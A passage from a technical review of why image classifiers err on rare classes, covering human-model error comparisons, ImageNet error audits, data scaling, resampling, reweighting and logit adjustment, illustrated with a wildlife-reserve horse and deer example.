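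In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people. Only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were also as consistent with people as people are with one another. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level.

Part of that shortfall follows from how kappa is calculated. People averaged 75% correct on the larger set that these silhouettes came from. A model that gets 90% right cannot have a kappa above 0.50 with a person at that level, even if the person shares all of its errors. Such a model also makes only 8 errors on 80 pictures, so its kappa depends heavily on a few pictures. Athreya and Malladi deny that the result is an artefact of the measure, and there is some support for their view, because some models as accurate as the four leaders were less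 consistent with people.

The silhouettes and the model-vs-human pictures all show everyday categories, so these tests measure how distortion affects people and classifiers. They don't show whether both fail on the same rare animals.

### The errors that remained on ImageNet

Kappa also doesn't show what the errors look like. Vasudevan and colleagues used a slower method and examined every error, starting with the 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a network with 3 billion weights, made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. Five reviewers studied the pictures, the class definitions and other examples of each class, and discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

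About 44% of the apparent mistakes were not clearly mistakes, because the network was right, the picture was unclear, or the official label was wrong. The network labeled some unbaked bagels "bagel" where the official label was "dough". It also labeled a yellow car a taxi, although nothing else about the car showed that it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same model with the same style of number plate.

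That left 378 mistakes. The reviewers rated about 40% of these as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. These major mistakes were less than a quarter of the original 676, and less than 1% of all the pictures tested. In one of them, the network labelled a picture of pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Hardly anybody would make that error, but the pieces look a little like jigsaw pieces, so a person can see where the answer came from.

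The reviewers also sorted the 378 mistakes into four types:

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Object that is not on the list but resembles a listed class | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Answer suggested by the surroundings, or unlike the object | 13.8% | A desk with a screen and mouse labelled "desktop computer", with no computer in view |
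| Atypical member of its class | 7.9% | An unusual stove labelled "hamper" |

The chinchilla poses the same problem as the llama at the reserve. The official label for the chinchilla picture was "syringe", which was also in view, but ImageNet has no class for chinchillas. A person who had to name the animal from ImageNet's list might well choose "hamster" too, but could also object that the list has no chinchilla.

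Atypical members of a class, like the brown dove, make up the smallest group. Their true share may be larger, because each mistake could be put in only one group. For example, an odd-looking kuvasz that the network took for a Great Pyrenees would presumably count as a confusion of similar classes. We can also learn little about rare classes from these shares, because ImageNet's classes have fairly similar numbers of training pictures.

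Most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, so Vasudevan and colleagues doubt that more pictures for a handful of classes would remove many of the mistakes. A second network, Greedy Soups, made fewer mistakes, but the mix of types was much the same, and about 36% of them were major.

The team collected 68 pictures from the major mistakes, choosing ones that at least three of four strong models got wrong. CoCa, another model from 2022, got 42 of them right after further training on ImageNet. The team had not used that version of CoCa to choose the pictures. An error that is obvious to people and common to several models can therefore disappear in the next model.

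### Photographs chosen because a network fails on them

The ImageNet review covered whatever errors turned up in an ordinary test. Dan Hendrycks and his co-workers deliberately searched for errors when they built ImageNet-A, the set of unaltered photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They kept only 80 of the 81,413 photographs they downloaded for dragonflies. They first used two versions of ResNet-50 to discard photographs that were too easy, which left 8,925. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear pictures by hand.

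The ImageNet-A team selected pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong and kept only about one dragonfly photograph in a thousand, so the error rate on ImageNet-A doesn't show how often a classifier fails in ordinary use. The team estimated that its graduate students would get about 90% of the pictures right, but graduate students had also chosen the pictures for being clear, which almost guaranteed that people would do well on them.

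What it did not guarantee was that other networks would fail too. The first scores, all from 2021 or earlier, were very low:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as many pictures | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 with a modified design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a network of a different type | 28.2% |

Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. These scores are old, and what happened to the 68 major mistakes shows how quickly such figures can become outdated. The scores still show that networks of that period shared many weaknesses.

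A person can see the reason for some of these errors. Networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and feeders with hummingbirds, much as the reserve's classifier might associate a fence with horses. Other errors make no sense to a person. The networks' answers for different pictures of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

None of this measures the effect of class rarity. The team avoided rare classes such as "snow leopard", and classes that are easy to confuse, because it wanted every error to be glaring. The pictures show common things in unusual views or settings, so they are more like the brown dove than the reserve's horses.

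The companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures of unlisted things that ResNet-50 confidently labeled anyway. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles a listed class, triceratops. A person who knows dinosaurs would say that the right name is missing. The test measures how well low confidence separates these pictures from ordinary ones. Random guessing scores about 17% and perfect separation scores 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, as expected from the way the pictures were chosen, and DeiT-base scored 24.8%.

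### Can people read adversarial images?

A person can see nothing in the altered sparrow that hints at the classifier's label, but some adversarial images do contain visible hints. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked people to predict how a machine would classify adversarial images, and people were often right. They also improved during an experiment, although they could not decipher some images.

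This result bears on the third question, whether a person can predict the error, but it doesn't show that people would make the error themselves. A person who doesn't mistake a pattern of yellow and black stripes for a school bus may still guess that a machine will. The result also depends on how the experimenter puts the question. People can pick the machine's answer from a short list when the image only faintly resembles it, but naming it without a list requires a much closer resemblance. People can't predict an error this way when the change that causes it is too small to see.

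Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether changes to a photograph that alter a network's answer also alter a person's. They showed people the changed photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". They generated some of the changes using a standard network and others using networks that had been through adversarial training.

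Changes computed for the standard network hardly affected people's answers, but changes of the same size computed for a robust network affected them greatly. At the largest size in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the team aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had been guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, had no such effect. Letting people view the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

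This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. A robust network relies much less on non-robust features, so an attacker has to alter features that people also use.

However, the changes were much larger than the one that fooled GoogLeNet. The limit was 30, measured as in the Squiggles experiment. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, that is about 0.077 each, or 20 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, compared with one step for GoogLeNet. People can see changes of that size. If a change gives a dog visible parts of a cat, "cat" may be a fair description of the new picture, and it counts as an error only because the experiment kept the original label. These images are therefore weak evidence that people share the classifier's error on the sparrow.

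The results from Gaziv and colleagues are evidence that searching for a change matters for people as well as for networks. They estimate that random changes of the same size as the ones found by search leave people's answers intact. Disrupting people's answers as often as the robust networks' answers still typically took a change about twice as large. That comparison is limited because an attacker can compute the gradient of a network but not of a person, so every change in the experiment was one that worked on a network first. Nobody knows how small a change could mislead people if the search could run on them directly.

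## Does adding real examples of a rare class reduce its errors?

The reserve's classifier was trained on only a couple of dozen pictures of horses. Collecting more usually reduces its errors on them, but each further improvement takes far more pictures than the one before, and some added pictures make almost no difference.

### How fast errors fall as pictures accumulate

Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, measured the effect on photographs from eBird, a website where birdwatchers record their sightings. They started from Inception-v3, a standard network of the time that had already learned from ImageNet, and trained it further on 10, 100 or 1,000 species with between 10 and 10,000 photographs each. The test had 30 photographs of every species, and no photographer's pictures of a species appeared in both training and test. This ruled out most of the near-duplicates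 that made the first camera-trap test of Liu and Burghardt too easy. The table gives the share of test photographs that the network got wrong:

| Training pictures per species | 10 species | 100 species | 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.4% | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| 100 | 26.0% | 29.8% | 28.5% |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 12.7% | not tested |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | not tested | not tested |

The number of species made surprisingly little difference when each had 100 pictures. Adding species gives the network more wrong answers to choose from, but the extra pictures presumably also help it learn features that are useful for all birds.

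Van Horn and Perona's rule of thumb is that the error at least halves with every tenfold increase in pictures. (The step from 10 to 100 pictures with ten species falls a little short of that.) Written as a power law, the error $E$ with $n$ pictures per species is

$$E(n) \approx C\,n^{-b}, \qquad 10^{-b} = \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; b = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$$

where $C$ depends on how hard the task is. The columns of the table give slightly steeper exponents, from 0.34 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the number of pictures removes only about a fifth of the errors. If the rule held for the reserve, its two dozen horse pictures would have to become 240 to halve the errors on horses, and 2,400 to halve them again.

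The same curve shows why it makes sense to focus data collection on rare classes. Its slope is proportional to $n^{-1.3}$, so if two species are equally hard to classify, one more picture reduces error about 8,000 times as much for a species with 10 pictures as for one with 10,000. But people seldom photograph rare species. Van Horn and Perona estimate that a few thousand birdwatchers took about a year to collect the eBird pictures, and that reaching 10,000 pictures for each of the top 2,000 species would take a century.

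### Which species get the pictures

All the species in that table had equal numbers of pictures. In another set of experiments, Van Horn and Perona started with 1,000 species at 10 pictures each and added pictures of only ten of them. The table compares this with spreading a similar number of new pictures over all the species:

| Training set | Pictures added | Accuracy on the ten species | Accuracy on the other 990 | Overall accuracy |
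|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pictures of every species | none | 24.7% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| 10,000 of ten species, 10 of the rest | 99,900 | 94.7% | 34.8% | 35.4% |
| 100 pictures of every species | 90,000 | 55.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

Training on almost 100,000 extra pictures of ten bird species taught the network to recognise those species but barely changed its accuracy on the other 990 categories. The accuracies for the ten species are rough because they come from only 300 test pictures, but the difference in overall accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

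This result is milder than that of Fang and colleagues, whose networks got worse at rare classes when the common ones grew a thousandfold. Here the ratio between the largest and smallest classes also reached 1,000 to 1, yet accuracy on the rare species rose slightly. But the 990 rare bird species together still supplied about 9% of the training pictures, whereas three rare classes next to seven common ones would supply less than 0.1% at the same ratio. The bird network also started with features learned from ImageNet. The reserve, with one rare class and many deer, looks more like the experiments of Fang and colleagues.

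### Better features, but the same wrong answers

Van Horn and Perona concluded that the network transfers practically no knowledge from common to rare species. Their own figures support a narrower conclusion, because they also ran what they call an isolated test. They took a trained network, showed it only pictures of rare species, and ignored its scores for all the common species. The answer was whichever rare species had the highest logit. In the experiment below, 900 rare species had 10 training pictures each throughout, and the number of pictures for the 100 common species varied:

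| Training pictures per common species | Rare-species accuracy, all 1,000 answers allowed | Rare-species accuracy, only the 900 rare answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| 1,000 | 38.6% | 50.9% |

Removing 100 possible answers makes the task easier, but the top row shows that this adds only about one percentage point. The rise from 35.0% to 50.9% must therefore come from better features. The extra pictures of common birds made the network better at telling rare birds apart, even though it had no new pictures of the rare birds.

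When the classifier can choose from all the species, most of that improvement disappears. In about 12% of the pictures of rare birds, the correct species scored higher than every other rare species but lower than a common one. The class prior explains at least part of this, because each common species had 100 times as many pictures as a rare one. Some of these errors may also occur because the common species looks like the rare one.

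The isolated test is impractical because it requires knowing in advance that the bird belongs to a rare class. But it shows that reducing the classifier's bias toward common classes can correct some errors on rare classes without more pictures.

Variety among the common classes also seems to matter. In the isolated test, giving ten species 10,000 pictures each raised accuracy on the rare birds by 4.4 points, from 33.4% to 37.8%. Giving 100 species 1,000 pictures each, which also adds about 100,000 pictures, raised it by 15.9 points. So a reserve that wants better features for horses would probably do better with photographs of many other animals than with more photographs of deer.

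Even so, transfer is an inefficient way to improve a rare class. By the power law, roughly 10,000 to 14,000 extra pictures of the 900 rare species would have produced the same improvement as the 99,000 pictures of common ones.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), a doctoral thesis, sets a stricter standard for transfer: long-tailed training succeeds only if it gives better results on a rare class than training on the rare classes' few examples alone. Van Horn and Perona made this comparison on four datasets with more realistic long tails. Networks trained on all the species did 0.3 to 3.3 points worse on the rare ones than networks trained only on those, so they fail this standard. However, the networks trained only on rare species had fewer wrong answers to choose from. When both had to choose among the rare species, the networks trained on all the species did 0.4 to 7.5 points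 better across the four datasets.

### Has transfer improved since 2017?

Recent work mostly agrees with the isolated test rather than with the claim of no transfer. *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation* (2025) cites the well-established result that training a network on long-tailed data and then retraining only its last layer on balanced samples improves accuracy significantly. The earlier layers must therefore have kept enough information about the rare classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses this retraining as a check on other methods, arguing that if it alone produces a gain on rare classes, researchers should not credit the gain to a more elaborate mechanism.

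Even in the isolated test, the network got almost half of the rare birds wrong, so the features still aren't good. According to *PI-H2T* (2025), common classes have so many examples that they fill the region of features around them, and pictures of rare classes land inside it. Its remedy is to blend features from common classes into rare ones. Wan and colleagues review several older methods with the same aim, such as measuring how much pictures vary within a common class and assuming that a rare class varies in a similar way. Researchers are still designing special methods to transfer what a network learns from common classes to rare ones, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't transfer enough.

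The network that people start from has changed more. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, the study of British camera traps, training on a tenth of the pictures (4,270, or about 150 per class on average) gave about the same accuracy on new images as training on all 42,719. Under the bird rule, a tenfold cut should have at least doubled the errors. But the starting network had already learned to identify European wildlife, so most of the animals were not new to it. The accuracy is also averaged over pictures, so common species dominate it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many pictures of red squirrels such a network needs.

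*StreetTree* (2026), a test of identifying trees along city streets, reports accuracy by how common each species is in the training data. BioCLIP, a network already trained on a large collection of biological images, was given further training and got 30.26% right on the most frequent species, 27.15% on a middle group and 20.60% on the rarest. A standard vision network got 17.16%, 9.32% and 5.14%. BioCLIP did better on the rarest species than the other network did on the most frequent ones, which suggests that suitable earlier training can help more than being common in the new dataset. Its accuracy was still almost ten points lower on the rarest species than on the most frequent. For models trained on web-scale data, a further question is how rare a thing is in that data.

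### How to divide a fixed number of pictures

Suppose the reserve can afford to label 10,000 more pictures. How many should show horses? Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that helps with such choices. It gives the expected error, or risk, for a group $g$, which can be any part of the population, such as patients over 55 or photographs of animals:

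$$\text{risk}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups. The $\sigma_g$ (sigma) term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the exponent $p$ sets how fast it falls. The $\tau_g$ (tau) term is the error that examples from any group can reduce, so it represents transfer. The constant $\delta_g$ (delta) is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

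Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. One had small photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes, and the network had to tell whether each one travels by air or by land. For both animals and vehicles, $\tau$ was practically zero, so pictures of one group didn't measurably reduce errors on the other. The exponents were 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, so ten times as many pictures of a group cut its error to about a third. For photographs of skin lesions, the exponent was only 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over. Adding younger patients' photographs didn't improve results for this group, but older patients' photographs did improve results for younger patients. On the three datasets without images, such as book reviews, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from the group itself.

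If the aim is the lowest average error over the population, the best split follows from the formula. Only the part with $\sigma_g$ depends on how one divides a fixed total. Moving examples from one group to another pays as long as one more example lowers the average more in the second group than it raises it in the first. At the best split the two effects are equal. If all groups have the same $p$, the best share of the training set for group $g$ is

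$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_{h} (\gamma_h\,\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

where $\gamma_g$ (gamma) is the group's share of the population. Take a group that makes up 10% of the population, with the same $\sigma$ as everyone else and $p = 0.5$. Then

$$\alpha^* = \frac{0.1^{2/3}}{0.1^{2/3} + 0.9^{2/3}} = \frac{0.215}{0.215 + 0.932} \approx 0.19$$

The group should make up about 19% of the training set, nearly twice its share of the population. If it is also harder to learn, with a $\sigma^2$ twice as large, it should make up about 27%.

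Raising the small group's share of the training set from 10% to 19% lowers the part of its error that depends on its own examples by 27%, and raises the same part of the large group's error by 5%. The average over the population falls by only about 3%. An equal split would lower the small group's error by 55% compared with the 10% set, but would raise the average by 12%. The average is a poor guide near the best split because it hardly changes there, while the small group's error changes a lot. Rolf and colleagues found the same in their experiments. Someone who cares mainly about horses should choose a larger share than the formula gives, or use a larger $\gamma$ in it to reflect how much horses matter.

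Using the formula to plan data collection is harder because it requires knowing $\sigma$ and $p$ first. Rolf and colleagues tried estimating them from a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, to find the split that would minimise error on the worse-off genre. For a new collection eight times as large, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten pilot samples. The recommended splits still did better on average than the alternatives the team compared, but the estimates vary too much to rely on a single one.

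The formula also leaves out part of the reserve's problem, because it cannot describe a case where more deer pictures increase the errors on horses. The part with $\tau$ can only fall as data from other groups arrives. In the air-or-land task, animals and vehicles were groups but not possible answers, so they did not compete with each other as deer and horses do.

### More pictures from the same place

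Everything so far assumes that new pictures are as varied as the old ones. Camera-trap pictures often aren't, because ten new horse pictures may all come from a single burst. These ten pictures raise the class prior for horses, because each one counts separately in the loss, but they add hardly anything to what the network can learn about how horses look.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona studied the related problem of training on pictures from few places. They trained a network on camera-trap pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations in the region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although both had the same kinds of animals. A fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, and the network can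 learn to rely on it.

They then used pictures cropped to show only the animal, and varied how many came from each location. Accuracy at the new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Using four times as many pictures removed about 14% of the errors, compared with the third or so that the bird rule predicts. The last doubling removed only about 2%. By another estimate from the same study, a class needed about 10,000 training pictures to have the same error rate at new locations as it had at familiar ones with 500. That estimate is shaky because the fitted lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes.

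The study gives only partial support for putting cameras in more places. Accuracy at new locations barely changed once the training set included more than two locations. Beery and colleagues expected the gap between training locations and new ones to narrow with many more than ten. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a later result that fits this expectation. A network reached 90% overall accuracy on pictures from 227 camera stations in Gabon, none of which were used in training.

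When a class has few training pictures, their number also predicts accuracy poorly. *Standing on Open Shoulders* cites a study of Canadian parks by Schneider and colleagues, in which classes with more than 1,000 training pictures had an average recall (the share of a class's pictures that the network labels correctly) of 97.1%, with very little spread. Classes with fewer than 500 averaged 75.0%, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Some of these small classes did very well and others failed almost completely, as one would expect if the variety of the pictures and the presence of similar animals matter as much as the number of pictures.

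### More pictures of the same horse

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed three-dimensional models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, in random positions and at random angles. Inception-v3 recognised the objects well in ordinary views, but its median accuracy over the 30 objects in random poses was 3.09%. Some poses put the object so far from the camera that people would presumably have missed it too, but many showed something easy to recognise, such as a bus on its side.

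They then added misclassified poses to the training data of an older network, AlexNet. Its error on random poses of the 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what those 30 objects look like from all sides, but very little of this carried over to other buses or trucks.

The experiment used one object per class, so it doesn't show how many different buses would have been enough. Alcorn and colleagues thought that many more objects might help. The networks are also very old now, and the pictures were drawings on a plain background. The result still explains why the number of pictures can be misleading, since 1,000 photographs of one horse are, for some purposes, closer to one example than to 1,000.

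### Species that look alike

More pictures can help a network tell similar species apart, if the pictures show the difference. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (Nishikawa, 2026) describes a classifier built to help stop wind turbines when protected birds of prey approach. It often confused two related species, Steller's sea eagle and the white-tailed eagle, so Nishikawa added more pictures of both. The number rose from 463 to 2,050 for Steller's sea eagle, with 1,000 of the new ones taken from videos, and from 1,069 to 3,069 for the white-tailed eagle.

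Recall for the white-tailed eagle rose by up to 38.6 percentage points. Before the change, 61% of the errors on this species were mislabelings as Steller's sea eagle, and afterwards 15% were. The network had evidently not learned the difference between the two species well enough. The class prior can't have caused the original confusion, because the white-tailed eagle was the more common of the two in the training data.

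Some of the gain may have other causes. Nishikawa also retrained the large network that guides the smaller ones, and the test pictures came from the same new collection as the added training pictures, which gave the new version an advantage over the old one. The video frames are also less varied than one would expect from their number, because each of the 33 videos supplied 16 to 31 of them. When he kept each video's frames together in either the training set or the test set, the final system's average recall was 93.5% instead of 95.5%.

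Sometimes photographs barely show how two species differ. *InfoTaxa* (2026) measured how much information a specimen's DNA adds to its photograph when a program identifies the species. Even for species with at least 20 specimens, the DNA added 0.97 bits, about enough to rule out half of the possibilities. The figure was higher when rarer species were included, so scarcity was part of the problem. Twenty specimens are still few, and a network trained on thousands might learn differences that this one didn't. But if two insects differ only in a part that the photograph doesn't show, more photographs of the same kind won't help to separate them. The same may be true of the street trees. Accuracy was only about 30% even for the most frequent species, so rarity accounts for just a small part of the errors.

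A better network can also reduce errors without more pictures. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, switching to a newer starting network and keeping the same training pictures reduced the number of roe deer labelled "fallow deer" by 69%.

### Wrong labels in a small class

Labelling mistakes harm a rare class more than a common one. Suppose the reserve's staff go through 10,000 deer pictures and label 1% of them "horse" by mistake. The deer class loses 100 pictures, which makes little difference. The horse class, with 24 real pictures, gains 100 false ones, so 81% of its pictures now show deer. Adding 100 real horse pictures would still leave 45% of the class wrong. These figures are invented, but the mechanism applies wherever a common class is easy to mistake for a rare one, so checking the existing "horse" pictures may help more than taking new ones.

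Nishikawa guarded against this by using a picture only if the video maker's label agreed with a check against an identification guide. When nobody can check the labels, a training method can limit the effect of wrong ones. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) softens the labels by dividing the probability among several classes instead of treating one possibly wrong answer as certain.

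### New pictures that bring a new shortcut

The reserve might get its extra horse pictures from a riding stable. Horses would then often appear in front of stable doors and deer never would, so the network could learn to recognise the doors. Compton, Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in medical images in *When More is Less* (2023). They trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, added X-rays from a second hospital to the training data, and tested on both hospitals. For each network, they divided the test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded the lowest group accuracy.

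Adding data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the new data came from one of the hospitals in the test. Compton and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in disease rates between collections. For example, pneumonia appeared in 6.82% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.31% in another. X-rays also contain traces of the scanner and the hospital, which networks easily learn to detect. A network trained on both collections can therefore lower its loss by predicting pneumonia more readily in X-rays from the hospital where it is more common, and it will then miss more of the cases at the other hospital.

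A changed class prior may explain part of the harm, which was more frequent when the added collection had a smaller share of diseased patients. But in 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, as expected if the classifier used the hospital as a shortcut. When the team kept the total number of X-rays constant, the share of comparisons with a worse result rose to 51%, so the larger amount of data had offset some of the harm. Discarding X-rays until the disease was equally common in both collections often helped.

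Rolf and colleagues found a similar case in their skin-lesion data. Of 16,965 training pictures, 7,401 came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out raised the probability that the network scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one from 0.890 to 0.905 on all the other studies. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a class prior that lowered every score for "malignant" by the same amount would not have changed it. The extra benign pictures must have affected which features the network learned to use.

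## What helps when few real examples can be collected?

Suppose the reserve's cameras photograph only a handful of horses a year and nobody nearby keeps any. The staff can still change how the training program uses their two dozen horse pictures, or add pictures from elsewhere, such as ones drawn by a graphics program, made by an image generator or found on the web. Using the existing pictures differently can reduce the bias towards "deer" that comes from the class prior, but it can't teach the network what a horse looks like from behind if none of the pictures show that.

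### Repeating the same pictures, or giving them more weight

Resampling changes how often the training program sees each class. *BAPE*, by Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes two forms: showing rare classes more often and showing common classes less often. With 1,000 pictures of deer and ten of horses, the program can draw each horse picture 100 times as often as each deer picture, or it can drop 990 of the deer pictures. Both make the classes equally frequent, but dropping deer pictures discards most of what the network could have learned about deer.

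Repeating ten pictures doesn't make them more varied. If 80% of all horse pictures include a fence, there is an 11% chance that all ten do. In that case, repeating them until the network has seen 1,000 examples gives it none that contradict the rule "fence means horse", whereas 1,000 separate pictures would include about 200 without a fence.

Repeating the few real pictures can even do harm, because the network gets more chances to memorise them. Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, using camera-trap pictures with 44 examples of deer, the rare class. Repeating those 44 to add 100,000 pictures made the network worse at recognising deer than training on the original unbalanced collection. The program randomly cropped, flipped, blurred and recoloured the pictures during training, but these small alterations did not prevent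 the harm.

A milder version of balanced sampling draws examples from each class in proportion to the square root of the class's size, which turns an imbalance of 100 to 1 into 10 to 1. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which both this method and a gradual change from ordinary to balanced sampling worked well for standard networks.

Reweighting leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies the loss on each horse picture, say by 100. Early in training this has much the same effect as 100 copies. But the push on the horse logit, $p_k - 1$ times the weight, shrinks as the network fits its training pictures. If the network gives a training horse a probability of 99.9%, the push is 0.001 before weighting and 0.1 after. At 100% it is zero whatever the weight. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out more generally in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that a network with no training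 loss remains optimal under any weighting. This seriously limits reweighting, since networks typically get nearly all their training pictures right.

Newer weighting schemes also take the network's confidence into account. Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning*, give more weight to pictures on which the network is unsure. For these, their weight is

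$$\Omega = (e - f_c)^{\,\omega - p_t}$$

where $f_c$ is the class's share of the training data, $p_t$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and $\omega$ is a chosen confidence level between 0 and 1. The weight can never exceed $e$, about 2.7, which keeps training stable. But class size barely affects it. If the largest class makes up 5% of the data, an unsure prediction on the rarest class gets at most about 2% more weight than an equally unsure one on the largest. Any gain on rare classes must therefore come mainly from the emphasis on difficult pictures.

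### Subtracting the class prior

Logit adjustment corrects the scores directly. Menon and colleagues start from the balanced error, which is the error rate of each class averaged over the classes. Every class counts equally in this average, so the best answer for a picture $x$ is the class that is most likely to produce such a picture, however common the class is. That is the class $k$ with the highest $P(x \mid k)$. By Bayes' rule,

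$$P(x \mid k) \;\propto\; \frac{P(k \mid x)}{P(k)}$$

An ordinary network estimates $P(k \mid x)$, and its logit $z_k$ is the logarithm of that estimate plus a constant that is the same for all classes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_k \,\big(z_k - \tau \ln \pi_k\big)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training data, and $\tau$ (tau) sets the strength of the correction. The derivation gives $\tau = 1$.

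With 100 deer for every horse, $\ln \pi$ is about −0.01 for deer and −4.62 for horses. Suppose a picture has a deer logit of 4 and a horse logit of 1. After the subtraction they are 4.01 and 5.62, so the answer changes from "deer" to "horse". The answer changes in the same way for every picture whose deer logit was higher by less than 4.6. The classifier now answers "deer" only if it originally gave deer a probability above 99%.

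The cost shows up in the earlier example of 10,000 deer and 100 horses, where the unadjusted classifier calls the 100 blurred deer and 20 blurred horses all deer. After the adjustment it calls them all horses. If it gets every clear picture right, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Horses labelled correctly | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Deer labelled correctly | 10,000 of 10,000 | 9,900 of 10,000 |
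| Accuracy over all pictures | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Average of the two class accuracies | 90.0% | 99.5% |
| "Horse" answers that are correct | 80 of 80 | 100 of 200 |

Deer accuracy falls by only one point, but half of the "horse" answers are now wrong. That is fine if somebody checks every reported horse, but much less so if the reserve uses the answers to count horses. A value of $\tau$ between 0 and 1 gives a compromise.

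On real datasets the gains are smaller, because the prior is only part of the problem. Menon and colleagues trained standard networks and then subtracted the log prior with $\tau = 1$, which reduced the balanced error from 53.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet-LT and from 38.7% to 34.0% on iNaturalist 2018. On a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100 to 1, the error fell from 27.2% to 22.6%, and to 19.1% with the best $\tau$. The best $\tau$ can differ from 1 because the derivation assumes that the network's probabilities are right, and they are often unreliable.

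One can also build the correction into training. The program adds $\ln \pi_k$ to each logit while it calculates the loss, and leaves it out when the classifier is in use:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{\pi_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_k \pi_k\, e^{z_k}}$$

During training, "deer" then gets a head start of 4.6 points without the network having to learn it. To classify the training horses correctly, the network has to raise their horse logits enough to overcome that head start. When the head start is removed after training, the horses keep the higher scores. This version did slightly better than the subtraction in most of the tests by Menon and colleagues, with a balanced error of 48.9% on ImageNet-LT. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that other researchers call the same loss balanced softmax.

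That work also warns that test pictures of a rare class can differ greatly from all the training pictures, a case the derivation does not account for. If all two dozen training pictures of horses were taken in daylight, a picture of a horse at night may get such a low horse logit that adding 4.6 doesn't help.

### Correcting the same bias twice

Balanced sampling and logit adjustment both remove the class prior, so using them together removes it twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tests this on CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with a 100-to-1 imbalance. All three versions also used the paper's own method for varying the training images.

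| Correction | Common classes | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

The combination scored 5.3 points higher than logit adjustment alone on rare classes but 13.7 points lower on common ones. Menon and colleagues had warned against the similar mistake of subtracting the prior from the outputs of a network trained with the adjusted loss. In the deer example, a double correction would make the classifier predict "horse" unless the evidence for deer was more than 100 times as strong as that for horse.

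A network may therefore score higher on rare classes only because it predicts them more often, not because it recognises them better.

### Retraining only the last layer

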